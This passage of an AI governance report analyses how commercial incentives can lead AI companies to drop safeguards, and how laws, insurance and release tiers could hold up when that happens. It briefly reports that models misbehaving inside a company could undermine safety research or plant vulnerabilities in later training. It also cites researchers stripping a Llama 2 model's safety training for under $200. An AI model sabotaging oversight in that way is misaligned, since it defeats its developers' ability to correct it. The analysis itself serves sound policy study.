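| Independent audits of frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Probably, if auditors can publish bad results | Perhaps, since the rules would cover few other companies |
| Limits on open-weight models (companies selling closed models) | Only for models with dangerous abilities that people can't already download | Hard to tell, because they publish few models |
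| Legal protection for distillation (Meta) | Yes for harmless models, doubtful for dangerous ones | Doubtful, given the old Llama licences |
| A joint slowdown (leaders of several AI companies) | Yes, if the delay prevents enough harm | It would bind them most, but could also protect their prices |

A rule that passes only the first test can still be a good law, but its corporate support is likely to be temporary. Yandle pointed out that new technology can leave companies "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them", and they may then campaign for repeal. A developer that supports strict audits while it leads the industry might oppose them after falling behind, when each month of delay hurts it more. Legislators who need that developer's support should settle the important details while they have it.

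## Judging how likely a reversal is

A company that falls behind its rivals may drop its own safeguards as well as its support for strict rules. Outsiders can seldom predict when this will happen, but they can estimate how much would have to change first and watch for those changes.

### The condition

A company that cares only about money keeps a safeguard as long as

*G* > *C*

where *G* is what the safeguard earns or saves the company each year, and *C* is what it costs the company, including profit from customers it drives away. The benefit to everyone else is on neither side.

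The difference between *G* and *C* is the company's margin. In the earlier example of identity checks, the company saved $23 million and spent $10 million, so its margin was $13 million. If the checks had saved only $11 million, a small rise in costs would have been enough to end them. The company would ask customers for the same passports in either case, so we can learn little from a safeguard's strictness about how long it will last.

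Companies don't always follow this rule, because they may be slow to act on it or may accept a loss on principle. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic largely won in a district court in August but lost before an appeals panel in September, and that the company warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes Anthropic's losses from one of its safety positions that spring as real and continuing.

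It is better to admit that the rule sometimes fails than to explain the refusal by supposing that it pleased Anthropic's employees or its other customers. In this case, Anthropic acted more safely than the rule would lead us to expect.

### Six warning signs

Each of these changes can reduce the margin.

| Warning sign | Why the margin shrinks | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind rivals | The company becomes keener to win users | xAI loosened Grok's restrictions while Grok trailed ChatGPT |
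| Free substitutes | The safeguard protects less revenue | Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 after Chinese developers had released better free models |
| A new source of income | The company can profit from what the safeguard prevents | Advertising made daily visits to ChatGPT more valuable to OpenAI |
| New computing capacity | The company needs more customers to fill it | More chips would end the shortage that may have helped keep Mythos Preview from the public |
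| Pressure for cash | Income this year matters more than losses later | Anthropic has about $70 billion of payments due within a year |
| Lower liability | Accidents cost the company less | In the invented example, travel agencies bought half as much safety training once travellers bore most of the losses |

The evidence is fairly strong for Grok, but nobody has shown that advertising has weakened ChatGPT's safeguards, and the case for lower liability is only a calculation.

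A warning sign also matters only if it affects the safeguard in question. New chips make it more tempting to sell a restricted model, but they don't make it more profitable for a chatbot to flatter people. A company may also have enough margin to absorb the change. OpenAI kept its identity checks even when customers could switch to cheaper models that didn't require a passport.

Outsiders can easily see some warning signs, such as a competitor's prices or a free model available to download. Other signs, such as the OpenAI memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users, stay hidden for months. An outsider who sees no warning signs should therefore be only slightly reassured.

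### Escape clauses in safety policies

Companies sometimes say in advance what would make them change their safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards.

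The criticism that Fortune (2025) reported centred on OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements." But OpenAI can do so only if it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done, concludes that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Staying ahead of the worst competitor is a weak condition by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers and a rival's stop 60%. If an attacker tries both models and the results are independent, the attacker gets help from at least one of them 41% of the time. If OpenAI's safeguards stop only 65%, they are still stronger than the rival's, but the attacker succeeds 61% of the time. That change would fail the condition about overall risk. If the rival had instead published the weights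 of an equally capable model, attackers would succeed whatever OpenAI did.

The condition about overall risk is therefore the main constraint, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't have to announce an adjustment in those cases, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

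Anthropic went further when it dropped its promise to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards a model needed, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 24 February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

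An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a large team of top researchers. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it lost its lead. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic would wait until it had matched them.

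Neither of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if even one careless competitor is close behind. In that situation, a delay would hurt Anthropic commercially, because customers could go to the competitor, and it would also do less good, for the reason Kaplan gave. The commercial and safety arguments therefore both favor not delaying.

Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 repeats both the argument and the acknowledgement. Anthropic thus gave up its promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

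A conditional promise has some value because it at least tells outsiders which events to watch for. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, which goes too far. Anthropic also made it harder to justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. If it does so, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report.

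But a company can also rewrite the conditions. The July policy was Anthropic's fifth version in less than five months. Most of the changes may have been improvements, but anyone relying on a particular clause has to check that it is still there.

### Does Anthropic need the money?

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a leading AI company has bet on future sales. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the 2 November version disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

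Anthropic does not have to pay all of this now. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the earlier total. About $69.8 billion was due in the 12 months after September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Contracts worth $213.8 billion depended on conditions that hadn't yet been met or included a right to terminate.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due, and Anthropic also had to pay its employees. But revenue had grown 47% since the previous quarter, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover the year's payments twice, so Anthropic was not desperate for cash.

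Anthropic also showed smaller signs of pressure. Price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. An operating profit of $974 million had become a loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic were just short of such a target, a safeguard that drove away a few customers could cost it far more than those customers' fees.

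Long-term computing contracts can also make a safeguard more expensive if it drives customers away. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a year and uses $6 million of computing. If the company can stop renting that computing when the customer leaves, it loses $4 million a year. If it has to keep paying and nobody else wants the computing, it loses the full $10 million, two and a half times as much.

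While computing capacity is scarce, a new customer will replace one who leaves. Anthropic was still buying extra capacity at high prices in the third quarter, so the pressure from losing customers was probably weak. It would become much stronger if the new data centres opened after demand had stopped growing.

The counter-argument is that large customers also punish failures, and a company with huge bills can't afford to lose them. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in profit from each of ten banks. It could save $20 million a year by dropping a safeguard, but the yearly chance of a serious incident would rise from 1% to 10%. If an incident exposed the banks' data and made three of them leave, the company would lose $300 million. The extra 9 percentage points of risk would cost it $27 million a year on average, so it would keep the safeguard. If the incident instead harmed hospitals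 that weren't customers, and only one bank left in protest, the average cost would be $9 million and the company would drop the safeguard.

Large customers can also oppose safety measures, as some did with Anthropic's record-keeping rule for Fable 5. Financial pressure makes a company listen more to its biggest customers, which helps the public only when those customers want the same protection the public needs.

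A prospectus is a good place to look for this kind of pressure because it describes what could cost the company money. It is less useful for learning how the company could harm other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

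### From one company to five

An outsider can estimate the chance of a reversal by listing the events that would use up a company's margin and guessing how likely each one is. For the company with identity checks, those events were a push for growth, a cheap rival, and a technical defence against copying. Suppose their chances in the coming year are 5%, 3% and 2%. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 10%. The guesses may be poor, but writing them down lets other people correct them.

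If a company has a 10% chance of reversing a safeguard each year, the chance that it keeps the safeguard for three years is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of a reversal. If five companies each face the same risk and act independently, the chance that all five keep the safeguard for three years is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, so there is a 79% chance that at least one of them reverses.

Companies don't act independently, though. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's policy both make safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Suppose that once one company has dropped the safeguard, each of the others has a 50% chance of dropping it in each following year. The chance of at least one reversal is still 79%, because imitation only matters after the first reversal. But the chance that all five reverse within three years rises from about 0.1% to 16%.

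Companies may also reverse together because the same event affects them all, such as the release of a free model as good as theirs. In the extreme case, all five reverse at once or none does.

| How the companies behave | At least one reverses | All five reverse | Average share that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 79% | 0.1% | 27% |
| They imitate the first to reverse | 79% | 16% | 52% |
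| They always move together | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Which column matters depends on the safeguard. For keeping model weights private, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one company reverses. If one of five companies with equally dangerous models publishes its weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the other four protect the public much less by keeping theirs private.

A chatbot that encourages delusions mostly harms the people who use it. If one of five equally popular chatbots gets worse, four fifths of users are still protected, at least until some switch to it. The average share is therefore the better guide, and imitation is the main danger because it nearly doubles that share. The company can also correct its chatbot, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025, although that doesn't undo earlier harm.

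Identity checks fall between these two cases. A determined criminal needs only one capable model sold without checks, so a single reversal can do a lot of damage. But the company can bring the checks back and close suspicious accounts.

Companies can also copy each other's safeguards. OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In its February policy, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though this would not necessarily mean delaying a model until it had matched them. The example above leaves out this kind of imitation, so it may make the outcome after the first reversal look worse than it would be.

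### Keeping the best models for internal use

Most of the warning signs make a company want to sell its models more widely. A reversal might instead lead a company to stop selling its best model because it can earn more by using the model itself.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites Anthropic's figures from June 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

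Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each of which would earn $30,000 a year in profit serving customers. Used for the company's own research, the first 50,000 would be worth $50,000 each, but the rest only $20,000, because its researchers would run out of good experiments. So the company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. Then a better model starts designing experiments itself, which raises the research value of the second half to $40,000 a chip. Since this is more than the $30,000 each chip earns from customers, the company now earns more by using all its chips for research and serving no customers.

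Selling access has another drawback, because competitors can use the model in their own research or distil it. But research brings in no money until somebody buys the result, so a company under financial pressure is less likely to stop selling altogether. It could more easily use each new model privately for a few months before releasing it, or sell a weaker version.

Keeping the best model off the market would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, since criminals couldn't open an account to use it. But fewer outsiders could find the model's faults, and one company would get more of the benefits of the best AI. The model itself could also still be dangerous. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models that misbehave inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models.

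The two companies' policies cover some internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to AI agents used only within the company if they substantially advance the frontier. Once a model reaches the "High" level of hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. For a model that reaches the "High" level at speeding up AI research, the guidelines list only security controls. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would stop development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed.

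Anthropic promised in February that if it decides an internal model's risks go significantly beyond those of its public models, it will publish a discussion of them within 30 days. That gives outsiders some warning, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision. Outsiders can also look for a growing delay between a company's first use of a model and its public release. If the company doesn't attribute the delay to unfinished safeguards or a chip shortage, it may have found that keeping the model to itself is worth more than selling it.

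## Writing rules that hold when the profit motive changes

Suppose a legislature requires API providers to "log misuse." Every large AI company complies at once, because it already keeps records to catch fraud and attempts to copy its models. A year later, one company publishes its model's weights and closes its API. The law no longer applies to it, and criminals can run the model on machines that keep no logs. Another company keeps its API but switches off the software that detects misuse. It still complies, because it no longer detects any misuse to log.

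Both companies escape the law because it describes what companies were already doing when legislators wrote it. Legislators can close these gaps, but each method has drawbacks.

### Require a result or a practice

A law can require a practice, such as keeping records for 30 days, or a result, such as detecting 90% of the attacks that an independent tester stages. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a looser approach, in which policymakers state a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", without prescribing specific behaviour.

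An inspector can easily check whether a company follows a required practice, such as keeping records for 30 days, but the company can comply and never read the records. A required practice can also prevent a better one. If the law had required AI companies to store readable copies of every request, OpenAI could not have offered its system that leaves the records under the customer's control.

Results are harder to check when the harm is rare. If a company without a safeguard has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a clean record proves little. Regulators have to stage attacks instead, and companies may prepare for the test and neglect everything else. A broad principle is even weaker, because a company that has started losing money on a safeguard can decide that its model is "safe" without it.

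A sensible law would require AI companies to achieve certain results if testers can measure them, and otherwise to follow certain practices. For example, nobody can stage a realistic theft by a foreign intelligence service, so a law meant to prevent the theft of model weights has to require some security measures, such as limiting who can copy them.

### Attach the duty to the sale, the model or the company

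The one-line law applies only to companies that sell access in a particular way, which makes them easy to find and exempts hobbyists. But the duty ends when the company publishes the model's weights, and it never covers a model that the company uses only for its own research.

If the duty depends on what the model can do, it applies however the company distributes the model. But someone has to test for dangerous abilities, and testing every model would be wasteful. Regulators can use the amount of computing used in training as a first filter. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that this is easy to measure and that a high threshold exempts small developers. However, distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a large one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, therefore argue that computing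 power should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run can bring a model under stricter rules, but a model that turns out to be dangerous isn't exempt because its training run was small.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever their models or uses. A developer could not escape such a law by changing how it sells a model or by keeping it in-house. But the law would miss a small company that turned someone else's published model into a dangerous one. Legislators can combine these approaches by using a company's size or computing power to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else the company must do.

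### When a law rewards openness

Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, exempt open-source models from certain duties, which works like a penalty for keeping a model closed. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) calculates when such a penalty changes what a developer does.

In their model, a developer has already built a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (everything public). A specialist company then adapts the model to its own field, which costs less if the model is more open. The two companies share the revenue. The developer pays a penalty if its model is less open than the law requires, and it prefers to comply only if the penalty is at least

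*p* = *θ*[(*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁ + *α*₀]

where

- *θ* is how open the law requires the model to be
- *α*₀ is the model's performance at the start, and *α*₁ its performance after the specialist has improved it
- *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model
- *ε* is what the developer gains in reputation from opening the model, per unit of performance
- *c* is the cost of running the model for customers, per unit of performance, which the developer avoids by opening it.

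The *α*₀ at the end is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. Both this cost and the lost revenue grow with the model's performance, so getting a company to open a better model takes a larger penalty.

Suppose the developer of a closed model keeps all the revenue (*δ* = 1), and *ε* and *c* are both 0.1. The table shows what the developer would do with a weak model, whose starting performance is 1, and a strong one, whose starting performance is 5.

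| Penalty | Required openness | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Opens it | Pays and keeps it closed |
| 4 | 0.4 | Opens it | Opens it |
| 1 | 0.6 | Withdraws it | Pays and keeps it closed |

A higher penalty gets the developer of a strong model to open it, whereas a stricter definition of openness doesn't and also drives the weak model off the market. Qiu and colleagues also find that with a weak model, some penalties leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the opened model so much. With a strong model, the rule at best moves profit from the developer to the specialist. Qiu and colleagues suggest adjusting the penalty to the model's performance so that the developers of the best models can't treat it as a business expense.

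Their analysis generally treats openness as good and leaves out safety risks. For a dangerous model, the same incentive works against the public. In the earlier example, a company would lose $50 million a year by publishing its best model. If complying with the rules for closed models cost $70 million a year, and open models were exempt, the company would gain $20 million a year by publishing. An exemption for open models should therefore exclude any model that would be dangerous to release.

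### Set a minimum now or wait

A legal minimum can be useful even when every company already exceeds it, because companies may later want to do less. In the earlier example based on Tsoy, travel agencies wanted 10 units of safety training for their chatbots, but only 5 once travellers bore most of the losses from mistakes. A law requiring 8 units would have no effect while the agencies chose 10, but it would keep them from dropping to 5, so accidents would rise by 25% instead of doubling.

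The best time to pass this law is before the reversal, while agencies already do more than it requires. An agency that buys 10 units of training loses nothing by accepting a minimum of 8. After the reversal, the minimum raises the agency's combined cost of training and accidents from $10 to about $11.13, so it has a reason to lobby against the law. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but in practice checking compliance would cost money even while agencies exceeded the minimum.

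A safety minimum can also make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, a company that adds *x* units of safety earns an extra *x*/2 and pays *x*², so it maximizes its profit by adding 0.25 units. The final product then has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

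Now suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49. It spends 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so it makes more than its old profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops working on safety, and the level falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Safety still ends up at 0.49 when Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate their shares after the law passes.

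With the equal split, a weaker minimum can do more damage. If the minimum is 0.38, the developer still gains by doing nothing, and safety drops to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing its work, so the law has no effect.

If the law instead requires at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company wants the other to do more, because it collects half the revenue from the other's work, but without the law it can't hold the other to a promise. A company may therefore ask for regulation even when it has no competitor to hurt.

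Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, and he attributes that effect in Laufer and colleagues' model to its stylised costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. In Laufer's formulas, the specialist normally adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a developer that neglects safety ends up with a less safe product and is worse off. The minimum forces the specialist to make up for that neglect. Tsoy's agencies aim for a total of 10 and already make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so a minimum of 8 gives the provider no new chance to do less.

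Real businesses probably behave in both ways. A bank that pays for every mistake may aim for a fixed level of safety, while a startup that adds a few features to someone else's model may not. Legislators can keep a minimum safety level for the final product from backfiring by setting one for the developer too. In Laufer's example with an equal split, minimums of 0.24 for the developer and 0.49 for the final product leave safety at 0.50, and they still apply if either company later wants to do much less.

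The case for waiting is that regulators will know more later. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose dangers become clearer both as companies expand it and as time passes. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a limit on how fast companies can expand the technology, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance. This matters because a government's incentives can reverse, as a company's can.

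*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Requiring a minimum of safety research early reduced the chance of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points. A ceiling on risk, which delays development late, did anything from raising that chance by 24 points to lowering it by 74. Delaying late worked well when, for example, safety research became more productive as AI models improved. These results come from a model, but they suggest that anyone who wants to wait should explain why safety research will be more productive later.

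Waiting doesn't necessarily leave companies free to release what they like, either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". With a written minimum, companies would at least know what they had to do.

### Require notice before a company drops a safeguard

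A law can also require a company to announce in advance that it plans to weaken a safeguard. With 60 days' notice, a regulator could check whether the safeguard still protected people, and customers could object or prepare.

Meta told outsiders nine weeks ahead that it would publish Muse Spark 1.2, but it didn't give them the evidence to judge that decision. A useful law would require companies to publish their reasons and test results when they give such notice.

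Requiring notice doesn't by itself stop a company from removing a safeguard. Attackers may also learn from the notice which protection is about to disappear, so the company might have to give some details only to the regulator. And if removing a safeguard takes months of paperwork, companies will be slower to try new ones. The law could reduce this problem by exempting short trials and by letting a company immediately replace a safeguard with one that does at least as well in the same tests. The notice period should be longest for publishing model weights, which nobody can undo.

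### Change what the company gains and loses

A fine deters a profit-seeking company only if the expected fine is larger than what the company gains by breaking the law. If a company would save $20 million a year by switching off its monitoring, and regulators catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $100 million. If the saving later doubles, that fine is no longer enough. Legislators can avoid this by tying the fine to what the company gained, or by letting the regulator stop sales until the safeguard is working again.

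Subsidies don't reduce companies' profits, but they cost public money and have to go to the right company. In the earlier example with 64 clients, the AI provider's training was worth 11.7 units to each client, so the clients added none of their own. If the government paid 20% of the cost of the clients' training, each would want only 11.2 units, less than the provider already supplies, so nothing would change. If it paid 20% of the provider's training costs instead, the total would rise to about 12.6. Tsoy suggests paying for part of such a subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

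Liability makes a company count some of the harm it does to outsiders, but courts can't collect more than the company has. Suppose a company has $20 billion and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, but save the company at most $10 million a year in expected liability, so liability alone wouldn't make the safeguard profitable. Insurance can help if the insurer charges careless companies more.

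| Insurance | Yearly saving to the company from the safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the risk | $50 million | Yes |
| Full cover, with the same premium for every company | $0 | No |

With a flat premium, the company wouldn't even buy a $5 million version of the safeguard, which it would have bought without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. The law would also have to require full cover, because the company wouldn't choose to pay to insure $80 billion of damage that it could never be made to pay for.

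*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers reduce more harm than they encourage. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but he gives evidence for both sides. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced premiums to win customers, and encouraged box-ticking. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because the market does little to discourage these. He recommends a narrow requirement that AI companies insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would forbid a company to use an insurer that it alone owned, because that would be self-insurance.

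With joint ownership, each company would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so it would have a reason to want them to be careful. But a few AI companies may not have enough money between them to cover a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens, and spreading any remaining liability across the industry. It acknowledges that such bonds are hard to price because AI companies know much more about the risks than outside investors do.

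Insurance is useful when a profit motive reverses because an insurer can raise a company's premium at the next renewal if the company drops a safeguard, without waiting for a new law. This only works if the insurer finds out, which is another reason to require companies to give notice when they drop one.

### The one-line law, redrafted

A better version of "API providers must log misuse" might read:

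1. This law covers any model that, after testers have trained away its refusals, can substantially help someone kill many people or carry out a major cyberattack. It applies whether the developer sells access, publishes the weights or keeps the model for its own use.
2. Any company that runs a covered model must be able to detect misuse, investigate it and cut off the user. The company must catch at least 90% of the attacks that an independent tester stages, while blocking no more than 1% of ordinary requests.
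3. A developer may not publish the weights of a covered model until an independent tester with full access to them has tried to make the version for release do the dangerous tasks, and failed.
4. A developer must give 60 days' notice before it publishes the weights or weakens a safeguard, and must publish its reasons and test results. In an emergency it may act first and explain within a week.
5. The regulator must review the tests and percentages every year. They stay in force until it replaces them.

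A company that switched off its detection software would now fail the staged attacks, and one that published its weights would first have to meet the very demanding third clause. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers tests in which experts retrain the model to be as harmful as possible necessary before an open release. Testers should also try other changes, such as editing the weights or merging the model with another. Current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

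So for now, the third clause would prevent developers from publishing most covered models unless they had removed the dangerous abilities themselves. This would be excessive if an equally dangerous model were already public. The regulator could allow an exception in that case, but it should compare each new model with a fixed list of older ones, so that companies can't justify each release by citing the one before it.

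Even the new wording can't do much after a release. If someone finds a way to restore the model's dangerous abilities a year later, the developer can't recall the copies or log what people do with them. The second clause would still bind companies that host the model, including small ones, but not a criminal with a powerful computer at home or a host in a country without such a law. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists provenance and forensics among the safeguards for published models. These might help investigators trace a modified copy to its source, but usually only after someone has misused it.

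### Bad rules, small companies and delay

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that detailed requirements can fix early assumptions in law. For example, a law requiring OpenAI's early reviews of GPT-3 applications would have forced the company to keep paying for them after automated monitoring became a better use of the money.

Review dates are the usual remedy, but their effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. A company that has come to dislike a law only has to block its renewal if the law expires on the review date, but has to win support for repeal if the law continues by default. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can itself change the AI Act's thresholds, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The center wants Congress to have a government agency develop a definition that changes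 with models' abilities. A regulator that can tighten a threshold can also loosen it under pressure, so it should have to publish its evidence before making a change, as the companies would.

The redrafted law could also favour large companies, as the compulsory audits did in the earlier example. But exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company develops it. Legislators could instead exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous, and pay for small developers to test the rest.

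Of the law's costs, the public would notice delay most. In the earlier example, waiting a year to publish a model cost the public $100 million and avoided an expected $200 million of harm. At that rate, sixty days' notice would cost about $16 million. If the extra scrutiny had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the danger in time, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the delay would be just worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for a model only a fifth as likely to do such harm, which is a good reason to apply the law only to models with dangerous abilities.

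### Tiered release

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping everyone out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making models more open as developers show that this is safe. Most models could remain freely available. For riskier models with clear scientific value, researchers would need approval to download the weights, much as they do to access medical data from the UK Biobank. Those without approval could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated system that lets them work with a model without getting its weights.

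Toh and Jain propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier AI. A model goes into the highest tier indicated by any of its capabilities, its autonomy, its field of use, or its purpose and safety record, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers, because no one verifies the decisions of developers who classify their own models.

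Tiers preserve many of the benefits of open models, but letting approved users download the weights is risky. If 1,000 researchers have the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In February 2023, Meta released its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox is much safer, because the developer can still shut off access. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

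### Defences for when dangerous models are public

Some dangerous models will probably become public regardless of any one country's laws. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and described the techniques for reducing their risks as immature. Governments therefore also need defences that don't depend on any AI company's cooperation.

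Defending against cyberattacks means finding and patching software flaws before criminals can use them. Defending against biological weapons includes checking orders at companies that make DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiling protective equipment. Suppose a new open model doubles the number of serious attempts to make a biological weapon from 10 to 20 a decade. If better checks on DNA orders stop three quarters of them, 5 get through, which is half as many as before the model existed. The checks work just as well if the attacker used a stolen model or none at all.

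These defences take years to build, and the companies that could provide them have their own profit motives. A DNA supplier that checks its orders carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the law should also set a minimum standard for checks. AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for disease surveillance, because most of its benefits go to people who will never be their customers. Governments will have to pay for much of it, and they should begin before a dangerous model is public, while its developer's restrictions still give them time.

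## How current laws and promises would hold up

No government has passed a law like the one drafted above. In December 2026, American AI companies operate under some old promises to the White House, a European regulation, a few state laws and the decisions of federal officials. How well these would hold up when a profit motive reverses depends on what they would still require of a company with a dangerous model if it published the weights, stopped checking who its customers are, or kept the model for its own use.

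### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased weights. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

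In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the companies' promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights. They looked for evidence that each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered the 30 questions for every company, 480 in total. They agreed on about 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

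The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Other points were too easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the promises led a company to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

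The companies did worst on protecting their weights, whether the average is the 17% in the study's abstract or the 23% in its results. The two figures differ because the study gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, a score of zero in one place and 100% in the other. Some companies may, however, have kept quiet about their defences for good reason.

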